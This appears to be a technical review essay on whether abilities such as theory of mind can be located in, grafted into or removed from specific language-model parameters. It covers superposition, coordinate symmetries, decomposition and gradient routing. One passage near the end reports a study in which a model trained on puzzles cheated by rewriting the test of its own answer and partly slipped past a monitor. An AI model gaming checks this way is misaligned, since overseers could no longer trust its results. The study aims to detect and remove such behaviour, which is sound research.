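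Choosing which parameters to keep can be a form of training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, using image-recognition networks whose weights were random numbers. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent without changing the weights themselves. One random network contained a subnetwork that recognised images as well as ResNet-34, a standard trained network, with fewer weights.

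The random network had learned nothing before the search, so the ability must have come from the choice of which weights to keep. Even a network with 1,000 weights has about $10^{301}$ possible subnetworks, and a search guided by thousands of labelled examples may find one that happens to work.

This makes it harder to interpret a mask learned by optimising task performance. The graft in RoBERTa copied fewer than 8,500 of about 85 million parameters. Specifying which ones takes up to about 125,000 bits, some 600 times as much information as the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained. A search with that much freedom could find a combination of changes that works well but doesn't reflect how the fine-tuned model does the task. The actual search was more constrained, because it began with the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most and took only 100 steps. ResNet-34 has about 21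 million parameters, so the random subnetworks don't show that a mask of a few thousand parameters could create an ability from nothing.

Two controls can help show whether a capability comes from the model's learned weights or from the search for a subnetwork. The first is to run the same search, with the same data and mask size, on a model whose learned weights have been shuffled. If the search still finds a subnetwork with the capability, much of the result is due to the search. The second is to remove the selected parts from the intact model and check whether the capability gets worse. Removing the best subnetwork from a random network would have no such effect, because the full network never had the capability. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found pass this second test.

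### Improving social reasoning with the model intact

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, April 2026) is the most direct attempt to improve a model's social reasoning by changing part of the model. The researchers ran two copies of the same model. The first, the encoder, read a transcript of a conversation, such as one in which two campers bargain over food, water and firewood. The researchers passed its activations at one layer to the second copy, the decoder, which then had to say what each speaker believed, wanted or intended.

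The method is called activation steering, but it involves more training than the work on the heads that detect outdated beliefs, which added a fixed vector to a model's activations. Here the decoder stays frozen, and its errors are used to train LoRA corrections in the encoder's early layers. After training, the same decoder uses the improved activations to write the next line of the conversation.

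The method worked fairly well. Human judges rated how well the replies took account of the other person's mental state, from 0 to 1. On 100 negotiation dialogues, the average rating rose from 0.165 to 0.485 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.140 to 0.565 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Li and colleagues see this as support for the idea that social reasoning is a "localized cognitive function", because training the early layers worked better than training more of the system. Llama scored only 0.310 when the whole decoder had corrections as well. But the two versions differed in more than the number of layers trained. In the larger version, the decoder was trained to answer questions about mental states and then used to write dialogue, so it may have scored lower because the decoder had become less suited to conversation. It would be fairer to compare corrections in the encoder's early layers with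 the same number in its middle or late layers.

The other evidence for an early location is that the decoder answered questions best from activations in the first few layers. When asked what one of the campers wanted, the untrained Llama was right 39.8% of the time when it read the conversation normally, 37.4% when it received activations from layer 0, and 2.4% when it received them from layer 24. But activations at layer 0 are still close to the words themselves, and the decoder is a complete language model, so it may be reading the conversation and working out the answer on its own. The drop at later layers could mean that the decoder can't read the format of those activations, even though they still contain the information.

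CoSToM therefore shows that changing early layers can improve social behaviour in a system that contains two full copies of a language model, but not that those layers could produce the behaviour without the rest of the system.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have transplanted parameters for theory of mind into a model that lacked that ability, or kept those parameters and removed the rest. Wu and colleagues altered the parameters they had selected and measured the damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly removed the units they had identified through comparisons.

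A transplant would be the easier of the two. The recipient must be a model that already understands the stories but fails to use what a character saw. If it didn't understand them, the transplant might just improve its reading. OLMo 2 7B is a good candidate because it nearly always names the object's current location when the last sentence contains "goes to get".

The donor would be a copy of the same model after fine-tuning on false-belief stories. It would also have to solve altered versions of those stories, since models often learn shortcuts from such training. A later pretraining checkpoint would be a worse donor because billions of other parameters would also have changed, so a failed transfer might mean only that the copied values don't work with the original model's other parameters.

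Researchers could then choose a mask on one set of stories and test it on others with different plots. They could score the graft as they would an activation transplant, by how much of the difference between recipient and donor it recovers, as a share of the total. The score should add false-belief and true-belief accuracy together, so that a bias towards the object's old location does not raise the score.

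A value near 1 from a few thousand parameters would show that a small change is enough to produce the ability in a model that can already read and track objects. To claim more, the researchers would need a second donor, fine-tuned on stories about outdated photographs. If a graft from that donor improved the belief scores just as much, the parameters would concern outdated information in general rather than beliefs specifically. The researchers would also need to graft equally large changes from other positions, and to repeat the mask search after shuffling the fine-tuning changes.

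Isolating a circuit would be much harder. The remaining parts would have to process English, track the object, identify who saw it move and output a place. The circuit would probably be large, and most of it would have nothing to do with reasoning about minds. The researchers would have to say in advance which of these abilities they were taking for granted.

Weight-sparse models might make the circuit smaller, but today's are probably far too weak to solve false-belief stories. Even the ordinary OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters stayed at chance on them, and a sparse model as capable as the 7B version would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues suggest using less compute by training a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one on a narrow set of tasks. In early tests, they changed the signal for the type of quote in a sparse model and translated the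 change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The same approach could be tried on belief stories, using an ordinary model that already solves them.

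## Does distributed representation rule out localisation?

Researchers have looked for social reasoning in individual parameters, neurons and attention heads. A long-standing objection is that networks don't store abilities in such units. If a network spreads each piece of information over many units and uses each unit for many purposes, researchers can't locate an ability by listing units.

Karl Lashley made the classic case against localisation in the 1920s. He trained rats to run a maze, destroyed different parts of their cortex, and found that their performance depended more on how much he had destroyed than on where. Critics replied that a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, so destroying the area for one sense leaves it with the others. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described the equivalent idea for artificial networks. In a distributed representation,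 the network represents each thing as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Researchers repeatedly found single neurons in language models that seemed to track sentiment, syntax or bias, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Critics objected that the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

### Three features in two dimensions

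One explanation for such neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. The networks were trained to pass a set of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more features than the layer had dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

The simplest case has three features in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart:

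$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and ignoring negative results. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −½ for the other two, so the network correctly detects only A. If A and B are both present, the result for each is only ½, which is why the scheme works only for features that rarely occur together. The table shows the results after setting one of the two coordinates to zero.

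| Feature present | Intact | First coordinate removed | Second coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A at 1 | nothing | A at 1 |
| B | B at 1 | B at 0.75 | B and C at 0.25 each |
| C | C at 1 | C at 0.75 | B and C at 0.25 each |

Neither coordinate represents only one feature. Removing the first erases A and weakens B and C, while removing the second leaves A unchanged but makes B and C impossible to tell apart.

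This is a serious problem for lists of coordinates but a much smaller one for lists of directions. Removing one feature's direction weakens another feature by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is a quarter in this example. In a model with 4,096 dimensions whose features point in random directions, the average reduction would be one part in 4,096. Halving a feature in that model by deleting coordinates would mean deleting about half of them, which would also halve all the other features.

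Superposition also differs from sharing, because two unrelated features can overlap in the same neurons and still have separate functions. The heads that Sahin and colleagues studied are an example of sharing, since a direction taken from photographs changed answers about beliefs. Describing the model in better units could separate unrelated features, but it wouldn't make a mechanism used for both photographs and beliefs specific to beliefs.

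Li and Subramani suggest that superposition is one reason their circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks were so unspecific, since two tasks that use different features in the same block will share that block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. But when they built circuits for Gemma-2-2B from features, which are designed to undo superposition, the features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were, and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next. Better units may therefore not give a stable list of parts for a task, although these features are themselves only approximations.

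### The same model in different coordinates

The value of a parameter depends on the coordinates that the model happens to use. Take one attention head, and leave out RoPE for the moment. Its score for positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_j^\top$$

so the two matrices matter only through their product. Now choose any invertible matrix $A$ with $d_h$ rows and columns. Replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q A$, and $W_K$ with $W_K (A^{-1})^\top$. The new product is

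$$W_Q A \left(W_K (A^{-1})^\top\right)^\top = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The attention scores and the model's answers all stay the same, but the matrix entries can look completely different. For example, a row of $W_Q$ whose only non-zero entry is 1 can become a row of 128 entries of about 0.09 each. A few important parameters in one version of a model can therefore correspond to many unimportant-looking ones in an equivalent version.

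RoPE removes most of this freedom. With RoPE, the score becomes

$$x_i\, W_Q\, R(j-i)\, W_K^\top\, x_j^\top$$

where $R(\tau)$ has the small rotation matrices $M(\tau, m)$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The change of coordinates now preserves the scores only if $A R(\tau) A^{-1} = R(\tau)$ at every distance $\tau$. If $A_{mn}$ is the two-by-two block of $A$ that mixes pair $m$ with pair $n$, this means

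$$A_{mn}\, M(\tau, n) = M(\tau, m)\, A_{mn}$$

Two different pairs turn at different speeds, so the equation can hold at every distance only if $A_{mn}$ is zero. Within a single pair, the matrices that satisfy it have the form

$$A_{mm} = \begin{pmatrix} s & -t \\ t & s \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a rotation combined with a scaling. A head with 64 pairs therefore has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

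So we can meaningfully say that an important parameter affects pair 40, but not that it affects the pair's first coordinate rather than its second. This objection weakens Wu and colleagues' count of sensitive parameters much more than their finding that those parameters cluster at certain frequencies. The size of the query values in a pair is also partly arbitrary, because doubling them and halving the matching key values would have no effect.

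RoPE does not protect the coordinates of the residual stream. If $Q$ is a rotation, one can multiply everything that writes to the stream by $Q$ and undo the rotation in every matrix $W$ that reads from it:

$$(xQ)(Q^\top W) = xW$$

Normalisation doesn't interfere, because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged. (One first has to merge the normalisation step's learned scaling factors into the next matrix.)

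Ashkboos and colleagues used this fact to compress models in two papers from 2024. *SliceGPT* rotated the residual stream so that some directions carried very little information, then deleted those directions. This removed up to a quarter of Llama-2-70B's parameters while preserving 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* used rotations to remove the outliers that make models hard to store at low precision. The rotation itself leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A rotation can turn a value of 2,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates into a value of about 31 in each of them. It can also spread a super weight over all the weights through which its neuron writes to the stream.

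The neuron itself would stay where it was. A feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons changes the result. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the two values by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ again. One can reorder neurons without changing the result but can't replace them with mixtures, so a list of neurons is less arbitrary than a list of residual-stream coordinates.

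Training also favours some coordinates. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts each parameter's step using that parameter's recent gradients, so it would train a rotated model differently. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found evidence that this is why trained models have outliers in particular coordinates of the residual stream.

The sparse sets that researchers find are therefore real properties of the models as released, and they matter to anyone compressing those models. But the 0.001% figure is not a property of the function the model computes. One could test how much it depends on coordinates by rotating Llama-3-8B's residual stream and repeating Wu and colleagues' search. I expect the same damage would then require many more parameters.

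### Relearning after pruning

A model may also recover an ability by moving it to other neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez deleted the neurons most strongly associated with a concept from small language models, then trained the models further. Performance recovered quickly. Some concepts had moved to earlier layers, and others to neurons that already responded to similar things. Unlike self-repair within a single run, this kind of recovery changes the parameters.

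*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that pruned models may relearn so fast because it is very hard to identify exactly which parts of a trained network a task uses, so the pruning may have missed some. But fast relearning doesn't prove this, because a model that retains related concepts can relearn quickly even if the pruning missed nothing. A fairer test compares the pruned model with one that never learned the concept.

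*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) makes this kind of comparison for knowledge of biology. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, then measured how many steps of further training on biology each needed to match an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps. Another was trained on all the articles, and then its representations of biology were corrupted with a standard unlearning method. It needed only 50 steps, so most of its knowledge of biology had evidently survived.

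The same approach could show whether Wu and colleagues' alteration removes the ability or only blocks access to it. If a few steps of training on ordinary web text, with no stories about beliefs, restored the false-belief scores, the ability must have survived in the other parameters.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues seemed to confirm that knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to change it. They added noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model could no longer output the correct city. They then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers was especially effective at recovering the correct answer, and editing the weights of one such layer could make the model output a different city.

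Hase and colleagues tested the connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at many layers. The restoration results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. This can happen because information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the answer, and a strong enough change at any of them can override it. A successful edit therefore need not show where the model normally stores the fact.

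Earlier researchers had proposed that individual "knowledge neurons" store facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) showed that the methods used to edit these facts could also change a model's grammar, such as whether it uses "this" or "these" before a noun. They also found that edited facts often failed to carry over to rephrased or reversed statements. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns of expression that do not amount to knowledge. Their argument also applies to social reasoning, since a change that makes a model answer "drawer" may only make that word more likely.

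Later work suggests that localisation can help with model editing if it identifies a mechanism as well as its location. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) found that edits to the parts of a model that retrieve facts worked across more question formats and were harder to reverse by retraining than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

### Parts that are directions in parameter space

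If single entries are the wrong units, one alternative is to divide up the weights in some other way. Suppose a mechanism responds to a direction $v$ in the residual stream and writes a direction $u$. The matrix that does this is $uv^\top$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $u_j v_k$. In a matrix of 3,072 by 768, it usually fills all 2.4 million entries, although 3,840 numbers are enough to specify it. Hundreds of such mechanisms can overlap in the same matrix. No list of entries would separate them, but one can try to write the matrix as a sum:

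$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Braun and colleagues introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition, in 2025. As Christensen and Riggs explain in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the original method treated the network as one long list of numbers and split it into components that add up to the original, only a few of which are active on any input. Each component was as large as the network, so the method needed a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these large components with small ones of the form $uv^\top$, which researchers can later combine into larger ones.

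Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model. A second network estimates how much the model needs each component at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with the weights

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A component stays on if the model needs it fully. If the model doesn't need it at all, an adversarial search can set it to anything from 0 to 1, looking for the combination of settings that changes the output most. The decomposition has to keep the output stable even under that combination. Otherwise, a method could create a separate component for every text in its data and reproduce the model's answers perfectly by switching on the right one each time, without revealing anything about how the model works.

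The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active components. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at any one token. Giving the method room for more components did not increase the number it used.

Some components acted across several attention heads. In the second layer, for example, one query component and one key component made several heads attend to recent words. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other components changed very little. A search for a single responsible head would have found only the one that did this most strongly.

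The work also shows how a test of sufficiency can mislead. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing the relevant outputs of the second layer's attention cut this to 1.5%, so the model relies on them. Yet with everything outside the proposed circuit switched off, removing the same outputs left the probability near 100%. With so much switched off, a few components could produce the bracket by a route that didn't work in the whole model.

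This decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the components that the second network marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal ruined the output. Two decompositions of the same model from different random starts produced components that matched only partly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5.

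Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the work of decomposition by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs. For CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, they found 1,638 components in the same four-layer model. With only these components, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but largely failed on other code and on English. However, they couldn't delete all 1,638 to remove only its knowledge of CSS, because many were also active on other text. Only a minority were specific to CSS, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. A set of components can therefore be enough for an ability, given the rest of the architecture, even if many of them are also used for other things.

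Their most precise edit was in a 12-layer model that had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found 248 components involved in completing these lines. Removing the components specific to either line erased that line's completion but barely changed other predictions. They then swapped the directions that the two components in each of two pairs write, and the model completed the lines as "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". Here, knowing the location did tell them how to make the edit. But these are short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit. They also warn that if a model has several mechanisms for one task, their method may find only some of them.

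It is not clear that these methods will work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that one can split a weight matrix in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split reflects what the model does. They tied each component to a feature in the activations and tested the result on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On the Qwen-3-8B matrix, it chose correctly 57% of the time with their components and 22% with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Guessing would give 20%. Removing their components also changed the intended features more selectively. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older method, whose developers designed it to decompose a whole model.

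The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is probably far too small to solve false-belief stories. The most practical way to apply this work to social reasoning seems to be targeted decomposition of a larger model, using belief stories as the inputs.

### Training an ability into chosen parameters

Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store something. Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, limits which parts of a network can learn from which data. In its simplest form, the update for a text $x$ is

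$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m(x)$ has a one for each parameter that may learn from $x$ and a zero for the rest.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters so that, in 13 of its 20 layers, the training signal from predicting the word "California" passed through a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted the signal only for "California". Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. Evidently a concept like this doesn't have to be spread across many coordinates, though in a normally trained model it probably would be.

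They call the spread to related words "absorption". Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related text that nobody routed. This reduces the model's errors on that text, so the other parameters are less likely to learn the same thing.

Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. After training on Wikipedia, they set these parameters to zero. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at predicting text about biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The model took 350 steps of retraining to recover its performance on biology, slightly more than the model that never saw those articles needed. Training with this method took about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

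One experiment measured how much knowledge leaks into the other parameters, using a model trained on English and Spanish stories. A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the parameters reserved for Spanish were removed, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than one million tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but it is uncertain whether this continues at much larger sizes.

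The reserved parameters made up roughly 2% to 3% of each block, a share thousands of times larger than 0.001%. These studies therefore show that a small region can hold most of a model's knowledge of a topic, but they don't show that a few thousand parameters can.

Behaviour can be localised in a similar way. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to Qwen3-8B and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test of its own answer. A monitor caught one kind of cheating but missed others. When it flagged an answer, only the second set of neurons learned from that answer. The trained model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers removed the second set, it almost never cheated and still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When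 they removed the same neurons from a control model trained without this routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time, so adding the neurons was not enough to localise the behaviour without routing.

Forcing a model to learn different material in separate parts can also harm it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a model in which repeated texts could change only one group of neurons and all other texts could change only the rest. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before the first group was removed, and removing that group did more damage to general performance as training continued. The remaining neurons had apparently come to depend on the group meant to be disposable. Shilov and colleagues may have avoided much of this by switching the reserved part off for some of the training text, which forces the rest of the model to work without it.

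Social reasoning would be hard to separate in this way. If a model normally uses the same heads for outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and Python variables, it would have to learn a second mechanism just for beliefs. Otherwise, removing the reserved part would damage all three abilities, or the model would still be able to answer belief questions using the shared heads.
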